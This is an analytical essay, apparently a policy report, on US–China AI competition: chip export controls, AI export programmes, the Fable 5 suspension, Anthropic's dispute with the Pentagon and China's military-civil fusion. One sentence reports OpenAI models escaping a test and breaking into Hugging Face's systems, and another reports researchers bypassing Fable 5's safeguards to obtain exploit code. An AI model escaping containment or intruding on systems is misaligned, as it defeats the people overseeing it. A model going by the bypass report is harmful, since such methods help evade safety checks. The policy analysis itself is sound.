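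Huang's written testimony also begins from the premise that America must win. But he argues that America benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and can get more of them than anyone else. David Sacks has made a similar case. On this view, a Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips also uses its software, keeps writing programs for it, and gives no money to Huawei. A ban gives Huawei a huge captive market, and the profits pay for better chips that it can later sell around the world.

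Nvidia benefits from the argument that selling chips to China holds back Huawei, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Much depends on what limits Huawei's production. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, each H200 sold in China takes a sale from it and slows its progress. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, H200s add to China's computing power and Huawei loses almost nothing. The second situation seems much closer to the truth at present, because Huawei's main limits are factory capacity and memory. That favours tight controls for the next few years. The case for selling would become stronger if China solved its production problems, though by then it would also need American chips less.

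The sellers' plan could also fail because China's government is unlikely to let its industry depend on Nvidia for long. When it discouraged companies from buying the H20, it accepted slower AI development to protect demand for Chinese chips. It could allow imports while they are useful and cut them back as Huawei's output grows. But Beijing's resistance suggests that it also thinks American sales would hurt Huawei, as Huang and Sacks have argued.

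The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China would be stronger if Huawei had unsold chips, or if its orders fell whenever Nvidia's sales resumed. The case for withholding them would be stronger if Huawei's chips had long waiting lists while Chinese companies also bought every H200 they could get. Comparing the price of renting an H100 in China with the price in the United States would show how much the controls still restrict supply after smuggling. If the two prices were about the same, the controls would be achieving little.

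The November rule may provide the best test so far. If it works, some Chinese developers will lose a large amount of rented computing power around 17 February 2027, and those that can't replace it should release fewer or weaker models over the following year. If Chinese models remain only a few months behind, it could mean that computing power matters less than US officials think, or that chips entered China by another route. To tell which, officials would have to know where the chips are, and Huang's testimony suggests that even the company that designs them doesn't know.

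## Selling AI systems to other countries

David Sacks's test of victory is that 80 percent of the world uses American technology, so winning depends on foreign customers. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, American Global Strategies similarly expects the contest to depend largely on which country innovates and wins foreign adoption faster. The firm wants the United States to compete on quantity and price as well as performance. It also thinks export controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful, because they hurt China less as China develops substitutes.

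### How sales could turn into power

Foreign sales help pay for research and larger factories, which lower costs. Once engineers in many countries know a company's tools, its technical choices tend to become the standard. Customers who have built their systems around a product find it expensive to switch. The supplier's government can then influence them by threatening to cut off service or by deciding who gets the next generation of chips.

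A supplier's influence over the countries that buy its AI systems depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is for them to switch. If they can switch easily and cheaply, the supplier has to win their business again every year, and its threats have little force.

Companies can usually switch AI models cheaply. A program sends text to the model and gets text back, so switching often takes only a small code change and testing of the new model. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an American model, and a Chinese one would do the same work for $200,000. If switching costs $100,000, the company recovers that in less than seven weeks. Rhodium Group reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending even as its developers used far more AI, partly by making cheap Chinese models their default.

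Models also have few network effects, as Arbel and Tokson argue, though developers learn from users' data. ChatGPT's app had almost 995 million monthly users in June 2026, which gives OpenAI a lot of data to learn from, but Moonshot has stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer users.

Customers are more tied to their suppliers in other parts of the stack.

| What the customer buys | What leaving involves | What the supplier's government can stop |
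|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Changing some code and testing | The model itself, at once |
| Open-weight model | Changing some code and testing | New versions only |
| Cloud services and business software | Moving data and retraining staff | The service, at once |
| AI chips | Replacing hardware and adapting software | New chips, parts and updates |
| Mobile network | Replacing equipment across a country | New equipment, parts and updates |

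Cloud services and business software give the supplying country the most power, because customers can lose access overnight and can't switch suppliers quickly. The United States is very strong in both. Rhodium Group counts 37 American companies that each earn more than $1 billion a year from online business software, and no Chinese ones. These companies can choose which AI model their customers get by default, although some of the companies already use Chinese models.

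### The American programme and the Gulf deals

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the rules exclude Chinese companies and technology. The groups that Commerce selects get faster export licence reviews, and American officials promote their packages abroad as part of what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu".

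The programme spent its first year mostly choosing sellers. The International Trade Administration (2026), which runs it, had received 78 applications by July 2026. In November Commerce selected 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Applications for help with particular foreign deals were due to open on 30 November, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) ("US launches AI export plan and invites companies to submit overseas sales proposals").

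Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The risk is greatest for data centres, because China has few advanced chips to export and most buyers would choose American ones without government help. The programme could make more difference in poorer countries, where buyers often decide based on price and financing.

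Pax Silica, run by the State Department, focuses more on supply. It began in December 2025, when the United States and partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain agreed in a declaration to cooperate on secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. In August 2026 the department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

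The biggest announcements concern the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's full allotment would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned power capacity.

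A year later the department agreed to let Qatar buy "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, even $20 billion would buy about 400,000 chips, nearly six times the 2025 allowances for G42 and Humain combined. Qatar still has to pay for the chips, power them and find customers.

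None of these three Gulf states is a democracy, so the sales fit poorly with the argument that democracies must keep the best AI away from authoritarian governments.

Washington is also sending its customers mixed signals. In the same week of November, Commerce selected the 33 groups and tightened the rules on sending chips to Malaysia and four other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the restrictions as compatible with promoting American technology worldwide, but a buyer in Malaysia might disagree.

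### China's free models and cheap networks

Chinese developers offer models that anyone can download. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads in 2025, or 41 percent of the total, according to Rhodium Group. American models had about 1.6 billion, or 31 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion, compared with 544 million for Meta's models and 484 million for DeepSeek's.

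Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test can download the same model thousands of times, while a cloud company can download it once and serve it to millions of people. In Rhodium Group's latest figures, the Western sites among the 20 most visited AI websites had more than 15 billion visits, and the Chinese sites had about 1 billion. Chinese models seem to have done best with developers, who compare prices closely. Rhodium says companies can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 percent by using cheap models for simple tasks.

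Chinese developers earn nothing from free downloads, so they still lack money despite their models' popularity. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate a licence. Charging more users would help pay for the next model but weaken the main reason foreigners chose a Chinese one.

Beijing gets less leverage from open-weight models than the download figures suggest, because it can only stop new releases, and customers could then switch to other models. China may still gain influence if foreign developers adopt its technical standards, or if its models spread its censorship.

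Mobile networks tie customers to their supplier for longer. Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. They grew in a protected home market, where Beijing reportedly reserved more than 90 percent of 5G equipment purchases for them. Rhodium Group fears that 6G, the next generation, could become a sales channel for Chinese devices, cloud services and AI. That is possible if suppliers bundle these products with their networks, but a Huawei network can carry American AI services such as ChatGPT as easily as Chinese ones such as Qwen.

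China has had much less success selling AI chips. Huawei reportedly tried to export small numbers to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the efforts failed under the threat of an American backlash. The United States has also made some trade deals conditional on the partner following American export controls, which treat Huawei's AI chips as violations.

China's diplomatic offer includes a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. It is likely to appeal to governments outside the G7 that want a say in AI rules. It would also help China promote its standards to the countries that buy its equipment.

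### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for work on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

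The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But if the account is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

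According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Users got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

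Cloud companies often promise that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. An 18-day shutdown reduces availability for the year to 95 percent. Most users could switch to an older model, but a company whose product needed Fable 5's abilities had no substitute from Anthropic.

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) describes the European reaction the next day as a "wake-up call". G7 leaders meeting in Évian, France, that week discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement to get around the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reports that the episode confirmed an existing European fear and strengthened the case for technological independence.

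Customers can lose access to closed AI models without any government order. After OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems, Hugging Face first asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and contained the attack.

### Europe since Gaia-X

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to use AI without permission from a foreign government or company. Europe was pursuing something similar for cloud computing well before Fable 5. Germany and France presented Gaia-X in 2020, hoping to reduce dependence on American cloud companies. The project drew up common rules for sharing data and combining services from different companies, rather than trying to build one big European provider. American and Chinese cloud companies joined, and the French provider Scaleway left in 2021, complaining that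 the project reinforced the status quo.

Common rules can usefully make it easier to leave a supplier, but they don't create another one to move to. Europe still had no cloud company on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft.

The European Commission's AI Continent plan, published in April 2025, puts more emphasis on computing power. The Commission wants to at least triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and help build as many as five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would hold up to 500,000 chips, about a month of Nvidia's Blackwell shipments at the 2025 rate.

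Many of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, so Europe would still depend on American supply. But under the plan, a cut-off would take longer to do harm. Fable 5 disappeared within hours, while a European data centre with a downloaded model could keep working for years without new chips. For many governments, this limited protection is more realistic than making everything at home. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a government may not trust them with sensitive work.

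Rhodium Group accepts that fears of dependence are legitimate but warns that separate national projects waste money. Each country would build data centres too small to run efficiently, and some governments might accept Chinese money and components for these projects.

### When the supplier can cut customers off

*America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), which Keegan McBride co-wrote for the R Street Institute, argues that threatening to cut off customers works only while they have no other supplier, and encourages them to find one. McBride and his co-author use this argument against the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which limited chip sales to many allies. They argue that Washington was pushing its friends away just as China was offering cheap open models.

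The evidence that customers are leaving American suppliers is mixed. Downloads of Chinese models are high, but CNAS found that most sovereign AI projects that name a foreign partner still use an American one. Governments can resent their dependence on American technology and still buy it, particularly if nobody else can supply enough chips.

Washington therefore risks less by being strict with chips than with models, at least until China has enough chips to export. When it used its power over Fable 5, a product that customers can replace quickly, it gave them a reason to switch.

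The US government could reduce the damage by limiting its own discretion. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process. A "trusted partner" status would reassure allies more if officials could not revoke it without notice. A future Congress could still change the law, so cautious customers would probably keep a backup.

### Whether only a coalition can match China

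Rhodium Group argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone. China has a huge protected market and enormous factories. Large sales at home let its companies cut costs and pay for research before they compete abroad. Rhodium proposes a coalition whose members would pool their demand and production, open public contracts to one another's companies and keep Chinese suppliers out of critical networks. If China cut off essential materials, the members would raise tariffs on it together.

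The claim is convincing for minerals, devices and network equipment, where the United States makes little. It is weaker for cloud services and business software, where American companies already lead the world on their own.

The proposed bloc may also be too small in some markets. China has about 1 billion 5G subscribers and the G7+ about 700 million. The bloc's customers are richer, but it would have to sell to other countries too to match China's number of subscribers. Rhodium Group expects those other countries to have 3.3 billion 5G subscriptions by 2030, more than China and the G7+ combined.

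Many countries don't want to choose between the United States and China. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes how the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN works with the United States on technical standards, with China on its AI governance initiative and with India on infrastructure and skills. He says this is a deliberate strategy that Western officials mistake for indecision. In 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, he and his colleagues found similar goals, such as accountability and data protection, even where the proposed rules differed. But shared goals don't show what a country will buy, and American conditions on chips can force a choice that ASEAN would rather avoid.

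Countries can also choose differently for each part of the stack. India increasingly buys its network equipment from non-Chinese suppliers. But India, Brazil and several EU countries have signalled that they will follow China in reserving for mobile networks a band of radio frequencies that the United States has given to Wi-Fi. A coalition might get India's support for keeping Chinese equipment out of critical networks, but it would struggle to keep even its European members if it required them to follow Washington on everything.

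## Bringing private companies into national strategy

The US government could cut off Fable 5 only by ordering Anthropic to do it. The government doesn't develop frontier models itself, so it depends on companies for nearly everything it might want from American AI, from equipping its forces to rewarding allies. McBride's third condition for winning is therefore that governments bring private industry into national strategy. He adds in Just Security that companies are well placed to decide who may build or use AI on the infrastructure they own. A government can't make much use of its country's lead if it can neither persuade nor direct these companies.

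American companies built their lead in AI while selling mostly to private customers, so inventing the best models doesn't require close integration with the state. The better argument for integration is that a state needs companies' cooperation to use AI for defence and to keep them from helping a rival.

### From buying to compelling

McBride doesn't say what integration involves. Governments do it in at least five ways, which run roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

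| Form | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Defense Department agreements with four AI developers, 2025 | Army contracts with private AI companies |
| Subsidy | $6.6 billion in grants for TSMC's factories in Arizona | Cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips |
| Shareholding or revenue sharing | About 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel; a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales in China | 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary |
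| Agreed commitments | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Safety commitments by 17 AI companies, 2024 |
| Compulsion | The order to cut foreigners off from Fable 5, 2026 | National Intelligence Law, 2017 |

A company that sells to the state can refuse the next order unless the government can compel it to accept. When a government instead takes a stake in a company or a share of its revenue, its control depends on the terms. The US government's 10 percent stake in Intel came without a board seat, while the Chinese government's 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with one. Revenue sharing can even weaken a government's control, because it gives officials a financial reason to approve sales they might otherwise block.

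### When a company's interests differ from the state's

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and usually knows more about the work. Here the government is the principal and the AI company is the agent.

The interests of private companies and the government clash most obviously over sales to rivals. Nvidia earns money on each chip it sells, but a stronger Chinese military makes the whole United States less safe. Nvidia also knows its customers better than the Commerce Department does, so officials have to rely partly on the company's account of who bought what.

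Companies also have too little reason to spend on security. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $1 billion and the rest of the country $9 billion, and that $100 million of extra security would make theft five percentage points less likely. On average, the spending would prevent $500 million in losses, but only $50 million of that would be the developer's, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. The government could cover the difference, make the security a condition of a contract or require it by law.

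A government with few suppliers has less bargaining power because it can't easily go elsewhere, while a frontier developer has plenty of other customers. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $200 million over two years, far less than Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

Companies can also change what the government wants. Few officials can judge frontier models themselves, so they take advice from people who build and sell them. For example, a former head of Google chaired the commission that called for more public funding for AI in 2021. The advice may have been good, but officials had little independent expertise to check it.

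The principal–agent model takes the government's aims as given. In a democracy, though, the government is itself an agent of the voters and has to obey the law. A company that refuses an official's demand may be putting its own interests first, or it may be protecting the public from a bad one. The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed for most of 2026 about which of these Anthropic was doing.

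### The Defense Department's AI strategy

In 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The strategy it issued on 9 January 2026 is far more ambitious and aims to give its forces the newest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that slows adoption, except those set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems face a funding review.

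Seven projects are meant to set the pace. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years. GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, has the clearest public results.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million a day in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok around the start of September (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*), and later that month the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil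 saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Because the June figure is daily and the September figure is weekly, they don't show whether use grew over the summer. Still, about two-thirds of the Pentagon's 3 million workers used the platform in one week, which is fast adoption for such a large organisation, though user counts don't measure how much it helped them.

The 30-day target looks harder to meet. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved its version of ChatGPT after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. Updating an approved product should take less time than approving a new one, but the department may still have to choose between testing less and waiting longer.

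Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that putting commercial models on military networks changes who holds decision-making authority. An officer who plans with Gemini or Grok depends partly on choices that a company's engineers made when they trained the model. The January strategy addresses this dependence by telling programme managers to build systems whose parts they can quickly replace, so that no supplier is indispensable, and by requiring AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". It sets a deadline of 180 days for adding that language.

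### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human deciding to.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in place. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

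On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

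Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company. The department still gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, his under secretary for research. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

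The government argued that a supplier of critical software can't keep a say in how the armed forces use it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Hegseth also argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should direct the armed forces. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful uses.

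Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared. Once the department has a model, the company can't change it, switch it off or see how staff use it, and the two limits are only contract terms. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation its executive had asked about.

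He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. This weakens the government's case considerably, because nobody disputed its right to buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Refusing to buy Claude would have kept Anthropic's limits out of military operations. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence, went much further than that aim required.

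### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. One, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it doesn't work. An early analysis in Lawfare conceded that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond what Congress had authorised.

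On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that Anthropic didn't meet section 3252's definition of a risk and that officials had illegally retaliated against it for criticising them. She noted that the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive areas, which made little sense if it thought the company was a saboteur. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

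The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic may have no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use old versions for ever. The point has some force, because the department's own strategy requires new models within 30 days. However, the department tests each version before using it, which should catch a model that openly refuses certain tasks but might miss a subtler bias.

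Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as targeting deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are compatible on the two statutes, since the 2018 law is broader and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. They conflict over motive, because Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The posts in which Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions support Lin's finding, since they attacked the company's politics. Michael's email of 4 March supports the appeals court's, since it suggests that he still wanted a deal and that the designation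 was partly a way to get one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

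The result will affect companies that have never argued with the Pentagon. Suppose a contract is worth *V* to a company, and refusing a government demand would lose the contract and bring a penalty *P* with probability *p*. If giving in would cost the company *C*, in money, reputation or principle, it does better to give in when

*V* + *pP* > *C*.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company says the designation has cost it billions. If the penalty is $5 billion, even a 10 percent chance of it means an expected loss of $500 million, more than the whole contract. Most of the government's leverage therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other business. If the government finally wins in court, such threats will be more credible against other companies too. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing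 Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

That leverage could hurt the government later if good developers decide to avoid defence work. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained in the spring of "substantial business uncertainty" while American companies were competing to lead in AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Appeals Court Rebuffs Anthropic in Latest Round of AI Battle*). There is little sign of a boycott so far, since OpenAI and xAI put models on GenAI.mil after the dispute began.

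### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after losing to the administration in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

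The vice president presented the accord as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Audits could help with the principal–agent problem, because they give outsiders some of the information that only the company has. They work only if the auditors get real access and have no reason to please the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the worry is reasonable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage securities,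 and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

In early December the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards, which makes it harder to know what expertise the auditors need.

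The accord mostly covers how companies govern themselves. Press accounts mention no promise about selling to rivals or about which military uses a developer must allow, so it leaves the year's two hardest conflicts unresolved.

### Who supplies China's army

Americans who want closer integration often point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. In 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it. The aim is for civilian and military organisations to share technology, people and facilities with each other. The State Council's 2017 AI plan also calls for universities, companies and the defence industry to coordinate their work.

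These documents set out Beijing's aims, but procurement records show more of what happens in practice. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, covers 343 contracts for AI-related military equipment from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned arms makers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, also of CSET, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but the army was also buying from universities and many smaller private companies.

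Both studies rely on published notices, which leave out secret contracts, and state-owned groups probably win a larger share of those. Even so, China's army seems to buy much of its AI, as the Pentagon does. Private companies' bids for these contracts are hardly evidence that the state has to order them to help.

China's army can also avoid the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic by downloading an open-weight model and running it without asking the developer. In 2024 researchers linked to the army described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. American forces can use open-weight models too, but the best ones are Chinese and the American ones are further behind the leading closed models, so the Pentagon would still need closed models if it insisted on the latest ones.

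### Whether Beijing commands its companies

Many people in Washington believe that Beijing can simply tell Chinese companies what to do, and it certainly has more power over them than the American government has over Anthropic. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and large companies have Party committees. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese executive who publicly refused the army's terms, as Amodei refused Hegseth's, could not expect a judge to rule that the government had violated his company's right to free speech.

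But a government can stop a company from doing something more easily than it can make the company succeed at something else. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed because of technical problems, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training. Other Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia even though Beijing wants them to support Chinese suppliers. Zhipu put AGI research first while the state's main AI plan focused on adoption. As far as outsiders know, none of these companies was defying a direct order, but they weren't just carrying out a government plan either.

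Beijing therefore uses the looser forms of integration as well. It offers companies contracts, cheap power and investment because it needs them to invent things that officials can't specify in advance. Heavy-handed control also discourages investors and founders from taking risks. In February 2025, after years of trying to repair the damage from its crackdown on technology companies, the government brought private business leaders to Beijing for a meeting with Xi. Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended.

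## Whether regulation costs democracies their lead

A Chinese company that works for the police can get footage from thousands of street cameras, which is hard to buy. McBride had advantages like this in mind when he wrote in Just Security that authoritarian states can gather and use personal data in ways a democracy never could. He also suspected that concerns about privacy and harm were holding western companies back. Either claim could be true without the other. Police data might help Chinese companies, for example, even if western rules did not hold western companies back.

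### What police cameras did for Chinese companies

The best evidence on data comes from the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022). In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, they matched 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. A company that analyses video for a police force may also be able to train its own products on that video. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces.

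Companies that win police contracts probably differ from those that don't, and a contract brings money and connections as well as data. The economists therefore compared two groups that had both won one. In one group, a company's first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person, and in the other from an area with few. In essence, they calculated

(*R*after − *R*before) − (*S*after − *S*before),

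where *R* is the average number of products from companies with data-rich contracts and *S* the average from companies with data-scarce ones.

Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to about 1.9 extra commercial products per company (a 20 percent increase), with a margin of error from 0.8 to 2.9. These companies also released 2.9 more products for government use (a 52 percent increase). The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province, so political connections are a less likely explanation.

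The economists couldn't see which data were shared, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They also counted products without measuring their quality, and the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

A follow-up, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), studied contracts that police signed after local unrest. It found that companies released about ten more products, an increase of 49 percent, within two years of winning such a contract, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The paper describes most of these products as small inventions and doesn't claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI. But McBride's claim about data seems right for facial recognition.

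### Why the result may not carry over to language models

Street video is of little use to a model that learns mainly from text. Developers get most of that text from websites, books and computer code, which American companies can collect as easily as Chinese ones. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If this is true, it suggests that Chinese government files did not already hold what the developers needed.

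If government data gave a large advantage in language models, China should also be ahead in them, or at least steadily closing the gap, and it is doing neither. The advantage could still exist, but only if the shortage of chips outweighs it.

Government data may matter more in other fields. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggest that their finding could apply to health records and satellite data, where governments hold far more than companies do. But their health example comes from a democracy, in a contract between Amazon and Britain's National Health Service. Democracies also have valuable public data, and can let companies use it under privacy safeguards if voters accept that.

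### What China requires before a launch

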